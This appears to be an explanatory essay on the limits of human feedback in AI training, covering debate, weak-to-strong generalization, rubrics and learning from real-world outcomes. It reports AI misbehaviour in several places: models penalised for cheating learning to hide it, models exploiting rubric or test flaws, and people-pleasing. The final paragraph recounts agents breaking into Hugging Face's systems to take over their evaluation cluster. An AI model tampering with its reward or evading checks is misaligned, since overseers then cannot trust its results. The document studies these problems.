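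Wen and colleagues had used a similar reading task, but with one model arguing for one answer. In a debate, an opponent can point out a misleading quotation that a rushed judge might miss. However, Khan's judges were able to understand the story and only lacked access to it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, another 2024 paper, by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate reliably beat having a single model argue for an assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate helped when the judge lacked information, but results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was less capable, which is closer to the situation that worries developers.

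A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the flaw. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with little more computing than its opponent, but only if the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how well people would judge such debates.

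Burns and colleagues asked what happens without any such help in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI. They used a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They measured the result as

share of gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

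Burns and colleagues used a model of roughly GPT-2's level to supervise GPT-4 on standard language tasks. GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and what GPT-4 would have achieved with correct labels. For example, if a weak model scores 60% and a strong model would score 90% with correct labels, the strong model recovers half of the gap by scoring 75% with weak ones. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

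The strong model can do better than its labels because it already has much of the knowledge the task requires, and the labels mainly specify which task to perform. It does worse if it learns to predict the supervisor's mistakes. Results were much poorer on the task closest to RLHF, training reward models on ChatGPT comparisons. A model may also imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because pretraining text is full of human writing.

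A more recent estimate of the limits is less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied chains of models in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. They measured performance in several games and calculated how often such a chain would succeed when the strongest system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, but only 10.0% in a game where the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code.

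Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, was cautious about all of these methods by late 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview introduced by Patel (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Catching more faults therefore also changes which faults the model learns to hide.

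### Skills that resist a checklist

Experts who can judge good work may still be unable to describe it quickly, because each rubric takes hours to write. Foody told The Verge that rubrics for consulting would start from a list of every industry consultants serve, then every kind of consulting in each industry, then every kind of report. With 20 industries, 10 kinds of consulting in each and 10 kinds of report for each kind of consulting, there would be 2,000 combinations, each needing its own rubrics.

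An environment also loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk reports that data companies try to sell a new one to as many customers as they can before that happens. A buyer that waits too long might as well have GPT-6 Astra produce the example slides, or even build the environment for making them.

The obvious way to save money is to have models write the material. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that this can work for rubrics if the model has a good reference answer.

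In programming, *SWE-smith* (2025) shows that much of an environment can be built automatically. Its software takes an existing project, introduces faults and keeps those that make the project's tests fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. The researchers collected successful repairs from a stronger model and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a good result for an open model at the time. But the method relied on code and tests that programmers wrote, and most offices have nothing comparable to a test suite.

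It is still unclear how much experts add for professional work. The customer-support environment in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* improved a model, but its developers left a comparison with machine-made tasks and simpler rubrics to future work. Greenblatt thinks models are already good at building environments once someone has a clear idea of what is needed. This agrees with Gunjal's result but does not settle who would supply that idea.

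Foody expects models to have the most trouble where there is "a lot of taste that isn't well-documented", as quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Brendan Foody*. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* calls knowing "what good looks like" the scarcest resource. An editor may know that a paragraph is lifeless without being able to say why. If she writes a rubric anyway, it will tend to contain what she can name, such as varied sentences or vivid details, and a model can add those without making the paragraph less lifeless.

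Models' writing seems to have improved less than their mathematics. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, tested whether models could write detective stories in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. They did better when she gave them part of an obscure novel and asked them to predict the next scene than when she asked them to write one. This suggests that pretraining taught them more about good prose than they normally use, and that post-training or the request itself may keep them from using it. This was one person's informal test, and others disagree about how good the best models are. The researcher Dan Hendrycks, for example, called Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing".

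Skills like this are a stronger argument against rubrics than against human data. A person can choose the better of two paragraphs without explaining why, just as Christiano and colleagues could recognise a good backflip without writing a formula for one. Comparisons can capture some knowledge that a checklist leaves out, although they also capture raters' preference for long, confident answers. Comparing long pieces of work is also slow, as GDPval showed.

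### Repairable faults and built-in ones

More money and better methods would solve some of these problems but not others. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review of more than 250 papers, Casper, Davies and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could solve it while still using RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require adding or switching to another method.

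Careless or unrepresentative raters are a tractable problem, because developers can pay people for more time, choose them differently and check their work. A reward model that generalizes badly from correct comparisons is also a tractable problem, since more varied data can help. People's inability to judge very difficult work is fundamental, because hiring more of them doesn't remove it. It is also a fundamental problem that convincing answers can mislead them. The review counts two trade-offs as fundamental too, one between cost and quality and the other between how informative feedback is and how quickly people can give it.

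Later work in post-training mostly supports this division. Stiennon and colleagues made raters more consistent through training and supervision. In mathematics, however, developers overcame the limits of human judgement only by switching to a different method, automatic checks. Step labels, rubrics and critics fall between the two because they break a hard judgement into parts that people may be able to assess. The review allows for this by recommending that developers combine RLHF with other safeguards, and its categories are a matter of degree.

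Two of the fundamental problems also apply to newer methods. Models can exploit flaws in a rubric or a set of tests, just as they can in a reward model. A single score also still can't represent people who want different things, which is one form of the conflict between values that Joelle Pineau described. A developer can train several reward models or let users choose between assistants, but someone still decides which differences to preserve.

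### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, say that models trained on human data are approaching a limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, because the most valuable new discoveries lie outside what people already know. They argue that models should rely much less on human judgement and learn mainly by acting and observing what happens.

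Silver and Sutton object to human ratings mainly because the rater usually judges an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert who reads a proposed experiment can reject a good idea because it looks strange, and training on that judgement teaches the model to avoid the idea. A reward based on the experiment's result would correct the mistake. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward. Their examples include exam results for an education assistant and measurements of heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. A person's report can also be grounded if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good, rather than guessing from the recipe.

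They also want models to learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. A health assistant could then find out whether its advice in January had improved someone's fitness by June. This addresses several of the earlier limits. The model wouldn't need an expert to demonstrate the best advice, it could learn things nobody had written down, and it would collect new data as its situation changed.

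AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind, is one of their examples. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that experience can add to human data, but feedback in mathematics is immediate, exact and easy to obtain. A company has to wait years to learn whether a strategy worked, and it can't try 16 strategies from the same starting point. Some mistakes are also too dangerous to make for the sake of learning.

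The other difficulty is choosing the reward. A fitness assistant that earns points for a lower resting heart rate might recommend exercise, but it might also recommend a drug that slows the heart. Adding sleep, weight and the user's own reports would help, but someone would then have to decide how much each should count. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine many such signals and adjust their weights according to the user's satisfaction. The user would need to give only a little feedback, and the system could correct itself if the user became unhappy.

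Their proposal still depends on people's approval, but they give it after seeing the result. Their judgment is therefore better informed than a rater's first impression, since they know whether the cake was good. But a model could still learn to please people instead of helping them, a problem OpenAI encountered with thumbs-up ratings. Under the proposal, people would need to write less and would instead influence the model by choosing which signals it learns from.

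Foody expects a less radical change. At Mercor, he says, customer-support staff answer the requests that an AI agent can't handle, then update its rubrics so it can handle similar ones next time. People still write the standards, but they do so in response to failures the agent has had in practice. If many companies worked this way, human-authored data would become a by-product of ordinary jobs instead of something contractors invent. Foody's company would also benefit from that future, but the arrangement doesn't require anyone to specify a single correct reward in advance.

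Christiano doubts that powerful models will need much experience of the outside world. In his interview with Patel, he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. If he is right, a shortage of real-world data might not slow AI as much as Kang expects. People would also have fewer chances to discover through ordinary use that a model had learned the wrong goal.

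When a model learns from the consequences of its actions in the world, it may be able to cheat by tampering with whatever calculates its reward. Christiano's lectures discuss an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and took over the cluster running their evaluation. Checking outcomes doesn't help if the model can change the check, so people have to protect the source of the reward as well as choose it.
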